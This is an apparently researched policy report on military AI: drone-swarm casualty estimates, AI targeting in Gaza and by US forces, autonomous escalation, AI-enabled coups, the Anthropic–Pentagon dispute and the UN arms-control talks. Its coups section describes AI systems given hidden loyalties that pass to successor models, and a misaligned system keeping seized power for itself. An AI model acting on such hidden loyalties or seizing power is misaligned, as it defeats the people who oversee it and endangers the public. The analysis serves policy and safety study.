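For 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million short-range drones for roughly $2.6 billion, or about $580 each. At that price, 10,000 drones would cost $5.8 million. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, found that 60–80% of such drones failed to reach their targets. If 30% reached their targets and half of those killed one person each, 1,500 people would die, thirty times California's threshold for a catastrophe. In a 2025 CSIS study, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate with autonomous navigation at 70–80%, which would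 raise the death toll to about 3,750.

That sum covers little besides the drones. It leaves out transport, launch sites, intelligence and staff, and it assumes 10,000 people within reach and in the open. The actual civilian toll has been much lower. UN monitors counted 395 civilians killed by short-range drones in Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025, while the two armies used millions of them. Most operators were aiming at soldiers and vehicles, so the figure doesn't show how many people the same drones could kill if they were all aimed at civilians. UN investigators concluded that Russian forces had deliberately targeted civilians with drones around Kherson.

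Automated target selection is easier for an attacker who wants to kill everyone than for an army that obeys the laws of war, because the attacker's software has to find people but doesn't have to tell soldiers from civilians. Jamming stops many piloted drones by cutting their radio link, but it becomes less effective as drones rely less on that link. Guns, nets and interceptor drones still work, and so do walls, because a small drone carries a small warhead.

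Longer-range drones cost much more. The cheapest drones can fly a few tens of kilometres at most, so reaching a distant city requires larger ones, such as the Geran type, for which outside estimates run from about $20,000 to $50,000 each. On the night of 7 September 2025, Russia launched 810 long-range drones and decoys at Ukraine, a record at the time. Ukraine reported stopping 747 of them, and at least four people died. But defences have a limit. If 747 were the most that Ukraine could stop in one night, a raid of 5,000 would leave more than 4,200 in the air.

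An attacker can also bring small drones closer to the target before launching them. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 of them in lorries and launched them beside air bases deep inside Russia. The service said preparation took more than 18 months, which suggests that amateurs would find such an attack harder to carry out than governments would.

The premise about small groups is the weakest of the four. Islamic State fighters armed shop-bought drones in Mosul in 2016 and 2017, but killed far fewer people with them than with car bombs. Software is easy to copy, but a group would still have to buy parts and explosives for thousands of weapons without anyone noticing. Even Ukraine, with a wartime budget and hundreds of manufacturers, has depended heavily on Chinese components.

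The premises are fairly plausible for a state. But a state that could field 10,000 armed drones usually has artillery and bombers too, and those have destroyed cities for a century. A swarm would also let a government try to kill only the people who fit a description and leave the buildings standing, without having to find thousands of men willing to do the killing.

### How armies already use AI to choose targets

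The most detailed account of AI-assisted targeting comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call interviewed six intelligence officers about Lavender, a machine-learning program that scored residents on how closely they resembled known militants. The officers said it marked up to 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. The army had checked a sample and found that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm the target was a man.

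The Israeli army disputed this. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the records.

If the officers were right, about 3,700 of the people on the list were there by mistake. At 20 seconds each, a single reviewer could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The officers also said that commanders accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant. People set that limit, and the software only let them apply it much more often. It is unknown how many of Gaza's dead were killed because of Lavender.

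American figures show the same trade-off in a milder form. An officer in the 18th Airborne Corps told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. If one in ten proposals were wrong with or without Maven, he would have to catch eight mistakes an hour instead of three. Maven's image recognition identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow, while human analysts managed 84%. Those results are for narrow AI and predate Maven's later versions. Georgetown University researchers found that about 20 people in the corps could do the targeting work that took some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

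The US military has since used what it called "advanced AI tools" in its war with Iran. It said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. There seem to be no public figures for the error rate or for how long each person had to decide.

### Machines that respond to machines

Two autonomous forces could also start a battle that neither government wanted. Suppose rival navies patrol the same strait with robot boats. One side's boats fire a warning burst when another vessel comes too close, and the other side's boats return any fire with slightly more. If a wave pushes two opposing boats together, one would fire a warning burst and the other would fire back more heavily, even though both sides' software was working as its programmers intended.

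The outcome depends on whether each response is stronger or weaker than the one before. If each is 20% stronger and comes ten seconds later, the fighting is about nine times as intense after two minutes. After ten minutes it would be more than 50,000 times as intense, but the boats would run out of ammunition long before then. If each response is 10% weaker, the exchange dies out. Programmers can choose the weaker response, but a navy that fears losing has a reason to choose the stronger one.

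Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, calls this a "flash war", after the stock-market flash crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon a large investor's program began selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought them and rapidly traded them among themselves. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, mostly within minutes. Then the futures exchange's software halted trading for five seconds. Prices steadied, and the market regained most of the loss within the hour.

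The crash is a misleading analogy for war because it understates some dangers and overstates others. Exchanges can halt all trading at once, and after the crash they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Rival navies have no shared authority that can stop them, and a sinking can't be reversed. But boats and drones take minutes or hours to reach each other, and they carry limited ammunition. Trading programs also interact millions of times a day, so a rare bad combination will turn up sooner or later. Autonomous forces seldom meet, which means fewer accidents but also very little experience of how they interact.

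There is no well-documented case of a flash war. In a war game that the research organisation RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. This was a single game with human players, so it makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how common it would be. The danger would be greatest near nuclear forces, where leaders have little time to investigate.

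### Coups without soldiers

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers to hold the parliament, police to arrest opponents and civil servants to keep the government running. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners ordered elite KGB troops to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out. The troops refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them avoided using force, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down the same night.

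Even dictators rely on others to stay in power, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-enabled coups*, the summary of their paper *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that advanced AI could remove this restraint. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists, whoever controls the systems needs fewer willing people, and eventually perhaps none. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely plotters, and think a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

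"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could openly insist on AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally, and replace staff with them. Someone who builds AI systems could hide a loyalty in them from later owners, and if those systems help build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on. Or a few people could keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else has weaker ones.

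Identical machines could make a coup easier because they would tend to obey or refuse together. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each is 80% likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 1%. If the 20 units instead run on the same model, and that model is 80% likely to obey, the chance is 80%. Real commanders are not independent, because they watch one another and tend to join whichever side seems likely to win. That makes human coups easier than the 1% suggests, but it also means a few early refusals can turn the whole army against the coup.

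No army has ground robots that could occupy a capital, and drones can fire on a crowd but can't do administrative work such as collecting taxes. A plotter would not have to replace every soldier and official, however, only the units whose refusal could stop the coup. Davidson and his co-authors are writing about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. That resembles what Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls "powerful AI": millions of copies that work faster than people and can control existing machines, though they have no bodies. In January 2026 he thought it could be one to two years away, or considerably further.

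AI could also make coups harder. Engineers could train a military model to refuse plainly unlawful orders and test it on thousands of simulated coups, which is impossible with human officers. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules and audits of roughly this kind. But armies also want weapons that obey orders. The June memorandum requires military AI to be "steerable" and "controllable". It defines the chain of command in terms of lawful objectives, but somebody still has to decide in the moment what is lawful.

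A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to keep it under control, so a misaligned system might keep the power for itself. That risk might deter a sensible plotter, but probably not one who is desperate or sure that the model is loyal.

All of this is a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet, and the argument gives little basis for predicting when they will arrive. But its explanation of why coups fail is well supported, and a state could gradually lose its protection against them by replacing guard units and surveillance offices one at a time, simply to save money.

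### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The Pentagon dropped Claude from Maven because of a contract dispute over two of the jobs that people can still refuse to do, firing weapons and watching citizens. Anthropic's contracts had never allowed fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the term.

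Amodei refused on 26 February. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he gave a different reason for each of the two exceptions. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for defence, but said that today's frontier models were too unreliable to run them and that the department had turned down an offer of joint research to improve them. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil-liberties groups, made a similar case to the court, describing how much data the department and other agencies collect.

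The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limits. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which backed the government in court, argued that a company embedded in military systems should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic answered that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use and gave it no part in operational decisions.

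That left Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreeing less about the uses than about who decides. But the Pentagon's promise to keep its uses "lawful" allows much of what Anthropic wanted to exclude, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons, and the purchases of personal data that worry Amodei are legal.

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked one designation in late March, but the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The appeals court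 weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology in wartime, according to the order quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

The final rulings split the same way. In August Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, struck down the designation before her and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (Reuters (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was meant for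 suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data, not for a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

The majority's worry is reasonable. An army should not go into battle with software that a company can switch off, and a company with that power would pose the kind of danger that Davidson and his co-authors describe. The June memorandum therefore requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. But it also treats a company's repeated insistence on contractual limits as grounds for ending its contracts, even though a limit that both sides accept beforehand is different from a hidden off switch. The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this again does not cover surveillance that is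 legal.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, former officials Nguyen and Horowitz see some good in the memorandum, especially its requirement that human commanders remain accountable. Nguyen points out that it does not settle whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits, and wants Congress to do it. That seems right, because a company can lose its contract, as Anthropic did, and an executive that interprets its own limits is a poor safeguard against a coup by the executive. Horowitz doubts that anyone will trust this White House to carry out its own accountability rules.

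Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. A victory for Anthropic would remove the label but would not oblige the Pentagon to sign a contract containing the two exceptions. By September the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

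## What international declarations say about AI in war

Governments barely mentioned war in the declarations they signed at Bletchley and the later AI summits. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and a 2024 Council of Europe treaty on AI leaves out national defence. Diplomats discuss military AI in separate forums, and nuclear weapons mostly in yet others, although an army, a bank and a nuclear headquarters may all use the same company's models.

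None of the texts from these forums is a treaty, but most promise some form of human control. They differ on whether people should control the order to fire, the choice of target or the information behind both.

### Voluntary principles for armed forces

The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and published a final version that November. By late 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed it, most of them American allies and partners, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states said that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, that engineers should test systems for their intended uses, and that armed forces should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also said staff should learn a system's limits well enough to avoid trusting it too readily. The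 declaration covers decision support as well as weapons, so it applies to a system like Maven. However, each state judges for itself whether it has done enough to follow the declaration.

The February draft also asked states to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The United States dropped that clause from the November version.

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short, general call to action. Russia was not invited. In Seoul in September 2024, about the same number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which called for human judgement and control over the use of force and repeated the nuclear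 clause. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing text, and neither the United States nor China did.

Support fell as the texts became more specific, but their specificity is probably not the only reason. The American government had changed since the Seoul summit, and it had also refused to sign the statement from the civilian summit in Paris.

### Votes in the General Assembly

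The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and has passed another each year since. The United States supported the first two but voted against the third, in 2025, as did Russia. A separate resolution in December 2024 covered military AI more broadly and affirmed that international law applies to it.

In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. That is about 84% of the UN's members. Such resolutions aren't binding, but they show that a treaty has wide support. The obstacle is that a few states with large arsenals object, and the forum that is supposed to write the rules lets any one of them block a decision.

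### Three years of drafting in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty whose five protocols cover particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

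The drafts changed considerably. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that a November 2024 version would have prohibited using these weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The December 2025 draft (CCW GGE, 2025) would have let states keep weapons that cannot be used lawfully, but only for training and developing countermeasures.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. They defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The last phrase excludes a system like Lavender if an officer approves each strike, even if the officer spends only 20 seconds on the decision.

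The definition may also be too broad. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, whereas the final one only requires them to be "operating together". Modern armies link many sensors and analysis programs to many weapons, and the combination that finds and hits a target can change from one attack to the next. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, Sari thinks states might have to treat a sensor or an analysis program as part of an autonomous weapon just because it could supply one with data. They might then have to put it through the legal review that many states must conduct for new weapons. The group's chair said the new wording means the same as the old, but the question won't be settled until states apply the definition.

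The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) endorsed a July draft of the report as a basis for negotiations but considered it incomplete. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions, one of which would ban autonomous weapons that target people or are triggered by their presence. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

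The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. The bus is a lawful target while the soldiers are aboard, but unlike a tank, it can return to civilian use and may be carrying ordinary passengers by the time the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the experts removed it.

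Austria's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that the text had become weaker still in the final week. According to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the delegate complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the result monumental. He said that it still required human judgement and control, and that people must be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

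### What the November conference agreed

The 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'*, 2026). He had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, but ThePrint reported in March that In den Bosch already expected states to miss that deadline. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

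The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. Its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the work should take place over the next two years and determine which weapons the law already forbids and which it can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The parties did not promise that the instrument would be binding or forbid anything.

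Most of the bargaining took place in private. The fullest account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Magnus Løvold (2026), who wanted a treaty and is scathing about the outcome. He writes that a proposal for a binding protocol by 2028 began the week with majority support. By Thursday evening all of its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", then a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 they were gone, even though the new mandate came under a treaty whose full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions".

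Russia's delegate had already said in September that existing law fully covers these weapons, that he saw no convincing argument for new limits and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States also opposed a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Løvold says both countries gradually weakened the text during the week, but attributes the last deletions to Russia alone.

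Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed the mandate as a significant step forward, while campaigners called it watered down. The mandate does go further than the previous one, which covered only the elements of an instrument and not the instrument itself. But Russia conceded very little in agreeing to it. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the result as a softened agreement to keep talking for two more years, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) stresses that it leaves open whether any future measures will be binding.

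Binding rules are therefore still possible within the CCW, but only if no party objects when the work ends. Even if each of the 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only 28% of the time, and on this subject at least two start out opposed.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate it outside the CCW. After CCW talks failed to ban landmines and cluster munitions, willing states wrote separate treaties banning them, in 1997 and 2008. The UN General Assembly can also open negotiations by a majority vote, as it did for the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Russia has said that moving the issue of autonomous weapons to another forum would be counterproductive. Several European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack, which is a discouraging precedent for any autonomous weapons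 treaty that Russia doesn't join.

### Pledges about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not said this before. The affirmation was a sentence in each government's account of the meeting, with no definitions, procedure or way to check it.

The United States, Britain and France had already gone further in a joint 2022 document, which promised human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The Seoul blueprint later used the same wording. In December 2024 the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for people to act before a president's nuclear order takes effect. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some pledge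 of this kind, though the pledges differ in wording and force.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which asked nuclear-armed states to keep command systems that use AI under human control. More than 100 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to the nuclear ban treaty called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control, and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons argued that the meeting had still influenced them, citing a British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a French law on compensation for victims of nuclear explosions,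 neither of which concerns AI.

### What people are supposed to control

A government can keep humans in control of the launch order and still launch because of a bad AI-generated summary, so it matters which parts of the decision process a pledge covers.

The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not a model that translates intercepts, ranks warnings or drafts the president's options.

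Read literally, the word "informing" in the 2022 document and the Seoul blueprint requires human control over every action critical to what a leader is told before making a decision, which would include assessing satellite data. But neither document defines "critical" or "control". An officer who forwards a machine-written summary is involved in informing the president, though whether that officer controls the summary depends on having the time and the original data to check it.

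The Geneva texts cover the choice of target and the attack itself, but they cover the information behind an attack only if Sari's broad reading is right. They do not cover systems in which a person gives the final approval. The American declaration does, but its measures are mostly training and testing.

People can also exercise control at different times. Suppose a commander sends a loitering weapon to attack any enemy radar within 20 kilometres during the next hour. The commander has chosen the kind of target, the area and the duration, but no one approves the individual strike. Governments would disagree about whether this counts as human control. The ICRC accepts such control for military objects such as radars, provided the commander can anticipate and limit the effects, but not when the targets are people.

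The July draft required that an autonomous weapon's functioning be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A radar-seeking weapon could plausibly meet this requirement, but a frontier model would have much more trouble, because engineers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer, and it may answer the same question differently the next time.

The most common qualifier in these texts, "context-appropriate", lets states agree by postponing disputes over which forms of control are appropriate. If each state also decides this for itself, as Russia wants, it is hard to see how a state could break its promise.

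### How anyone could check

Older arms control relied on counting weapons. Satellites can detect missile silos, and inspectors could count the warheads on a missile under New START, the last treaty that capped the American and Russian arsenals. The treaty expired in early 2026, as Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, noted in July.

Software is much harder to inspect. A state that let foreign inspectors examine its nuclear command software would show them how to attack it, and its engineers could install a different version the day after the inspectors left. Autonomous weapons have the same problem, because a line of code may be all that makes a drone autonomous.

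Control over a launch order is easier to verify than control over the information behind it, because the order involves physical steps that can be shown. Foreign observers could watch an exercise in which two officers must each act before a missile can launch. That would be decent evidence about the launch order, at least for the equipment they saw. The exercise wouldn't show how a warning reaches those officers, and no government will show a rival its raw intelligence during a crisis.

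For conventional weapons, a tamper-resistant log of who approved each attack, when, and what they saw could help investigators after an incident such as a strike on a school. The log would show if nobody had approved the attack, but it could not prove that an officer who approved it in 20 seconds had exercised any judgement. Investigators would also need the state to agree to hand the log over.

Armed forces could test their control by planting false targets or false warnings in an exercise and counting how many the headquarters staff reject. If the staff caught 27 out of 30, the true rate would probably lie between 73% and 98%. That range is imprecise but far more informative than a promise of "meaningful" control. A rival would have little reason to believe the published figure without watching the test, but a government that had never run one could hardly know whether it was keeping its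 own pledge.

### UNIDIR's forum

In October 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced what it called the first international forum for governments, companies and researchers to work on AI in military uses. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the forum belongs to a new centre on AI, peace and security, whose funders include the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. No REAIM text has had the support of all five, so their joint funding is unusual. Funding a research centre does not commit them to anything, however. UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do.

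AI is entering early warning, reconnaissance and many other tasks one at a time, and Geiss said it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control". Diplomats have mostly argued about the decision to fire, but humans may lose control gradually, through many small purchases that nobody thinks of as weapons.

Two other projects at the centre address actors that the declarations mostly miss. One is a voluntary framework for responsible industry conduct. Geiss argues that companies' design decisions determine whether military systems are reliable and can operate lawfully, and UNIDIR is consulting software developers, subcontractors and investors as well as arms makers. The framework will be hard to follow for an American company whose customer insists on "any lawful use". Anthropic lost its place in the Pentagon's systems over two limits it had set, and a voluntary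 UN guideline would not have protected it. But if most suppliers had adopted the same limits, the Pentagon would have had fewer alternatives.

The other project is about armed groups misusing AI. Geiss says these groups already use it for planning, operations and logistics, but he gave no figures. Armed groups don't take part in summits, so governments can act only indirectly, by controlling what the groups can obtain.

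### Binding rules or voluntary norms

Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law was written for human decisions. It places duties on states and people, and it is unclear who is responsible for an unlawful killing when a machine chose the victim and nobody intended it. Austria adds that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. A treaty could also make it safer for a state to give up a weapon, by giving it some assurance that its neighbours have done the same.

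Opponents reply that the law already forbids attacking civilians with any weapon, so a treaty would mostly repeat it. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war, which deserves a better answer than campaigners usually give. A weapon that reliably recognises hospitals might spare people whom a frightened soldier would shoot. This supports permitting weapons that pass a demanding test, but it doesn't justify leaving the test to whoever wants to use them.

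The practical case for voluntary norms is that they are quick to write, easy to update and able to cover things no treaty yet covers, such as decision support. They are also supposed to keep the major powers involved. That last argument was good in 2023, when the United States and China endorsed the same text in The Hague, but it has been weak since February 2026, when both declined to sign a non-binding text.

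The effect of a treaty without the great powers depends on whether it changes what they do. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but it used almost no such mines for many years, partly because of the stigma against them. In 2024, when the war in Ukraine made the mines useful, it supplied them to Ukraine despite the stigma.

The content of an agreement matters more than whether it is legally binding. A binding treaty that required only "context-appropriate" control would not resolve the dispute over Lavender. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would settle far more cases, because it doesn't depend on how anyone defines control. States could adopt that ban by treaty while they continue to test voluntary standards for the software that advises commanders. Neither measure would do much about errors in nuclear warnings. Exercises with planted errors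 seem the most useful step a government could take on that problem without anyone else's consent.

| Instrument | Date | Support | What people should control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French nuclear principles | 2022 | Three states | Information for nuclear decisions, and carrying them out | Political pledge |
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 states, with the US and China | Military AI in general terms | Voluntary |
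| Political Declaration | November 2023 | Nearly 60 states, without China or Russia | Weapons and decision support, through oversight, training and testing | Voluntary |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 states, with the US, without China | Use of force; information for nuclear decisions, and carrying them out | Voluntary |
| Biden–Xi statement | November 2024 | US and China | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Political pledge |
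| General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command | December 2025 | More than 100 states; US and Russia against | Nuclear command systems that use AI | Not binding |
| REAIM text, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of 85 states present, without the US or China | Military AI, including weapons | Voluntary |
| CCW expert group's elements | September 2026 | Consensus | Choice of target and attack | None yet |
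| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | October 2026 | 163 states | Autonomous weapons | Not binding |
| CCW mandate | November 2026 | Consensus of 128 parties | To be settled over two years | Undecided |
| Call by nuclear ban treaty states | December 2026 | 75 states, none with nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons, with a warning about command systems | Not binding |

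## Which catastrophe would come first

Governments and companies cannot prepare for every AI catastrophe at once, so analysts rank them. The rankings often differ because "first" can mean the harm that appears first, the first to pass a threshold for catastrophe, the most likely catastrophe in a given year, or the one with the worst outcome.

Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of a cyberattack that kills 60 people and a 1.5% chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000. If the two are independent, the cyberattack comes first about 87% of the time. But the epidemic would kill an average of 1,500 people a year, and the cyberattack only six. The epidemic also has a 12% chance of coming first, so a government that prepared for the two dangers in their likely order could face the epidemic unprepared.

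### The case for cyberattacks

A hacker with a laptop and a cheap model can attack a bank on another continent, without a laboratory or regulated materials. Thousands of criminals and spies already break into computers for a living, so AI hacking tools had experienced users from the start. Developers train and test models heavily on code, and a computer can often check within seconds whether an exploit works. An attacker who fails can usually try another victim easily.

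The lack of physical requirements for cyberattacks matters most for theft and extortion, since wrecking a power station also takes knowledge of the plant. There are thousands of practised attackers, so frequent incidents are likely. But many of these attackers have reasons for restraint, so their numbers are weaker evidence that an attack will cause mass deaths. Being able to repeat attempts easily also helps defenders, who can run the same models on their own code.

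OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that this coding model succeeded on about 90% of a set of challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real web applications. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, every model tested scored below 42%, the median for scientists with doctorates, though the models beat the median expert on a set of virology questions. The hacking tests had the model carry out the attack, but the laboratory and virology tests used written questions, so researchers have to guess how much the models' answers would help someone working in a laboratory.

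Cyberattacks have clearly come first, since AI agents have broken into real organisations and there is no publicly known epidemic that AI helped to cause. The first harm to pass a catastrophe threshold will depend on whether the threshold is set in money or lives. Johansmeyer lists nearly one cyber event a year that cost at least $800 million, mostly from before language models were widely available. AI might therefore only have to contribute to a fairly ordinary large attack for losses to reach California's $1 billion threshold, although only property losses count towards it. A cyberattack that killed more than 50 people would differ more from past attacks.

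### The case for military decisions

Armed forces already have bombs, missiles and trained crews, so AI could contribute to a catastrophe just by changing what a commander or president believes or chooses.

Armies already use AI to propose targets for conventional strikes, but much less is publicly known about its role in nuclear warning. The simulated nuclear crises do not show how often experienced officials would follow a model's bad advice.

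The argument also depends on a crisis in which a leader is close to using force, and politics largely determines how often such crises occur. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Eighty-one years without one are statistically compatible with a yearly chance as high as 3.6%, so the record doesn't prove that the danger is tiny. Suppose the chance is 0.5% a year and AI raises it by a fifth. That increase of 0.1 percentage points would be too small to detect in the historical record, but if a nuclear war killed 100 million people, it would add an average of 100,000 deaths a year.

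A conventional strike could pass a low death threshold much sooner. One large bomb on a crowded building can kill more than 50 people, and a mistake by an existing AI targeting system could lead to such a strike. This may already have happened without the public knowing, because the relevant records are usually classified. Such a strike might well be an accident, in which case it could be the first AI catastrophe by death toll but would not count as misuse.

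### The case for biological weapons

A pathogen can copy itself and spread to people who have never been near the attacker. Health services have to detect the disease, find a treatment or vaccine and get it to millions of people while the infection keeps spreading. One successful biological attack could therefore kill far more people than a typical cyberattack, and recovery would take longer.

AI's contribution is harder to establish. In September 2025 Chin knew of no credible claim that models had suggested new routes to biological weapons, so the main concern was help with known ones. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei thought models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but not one in biology, through the whole process of making such a weapon.

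The best available numbers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 leading forecasters, about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or not, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put this risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if models met benchmarks such as matching expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test. At 1.5% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in five years is about 7%.

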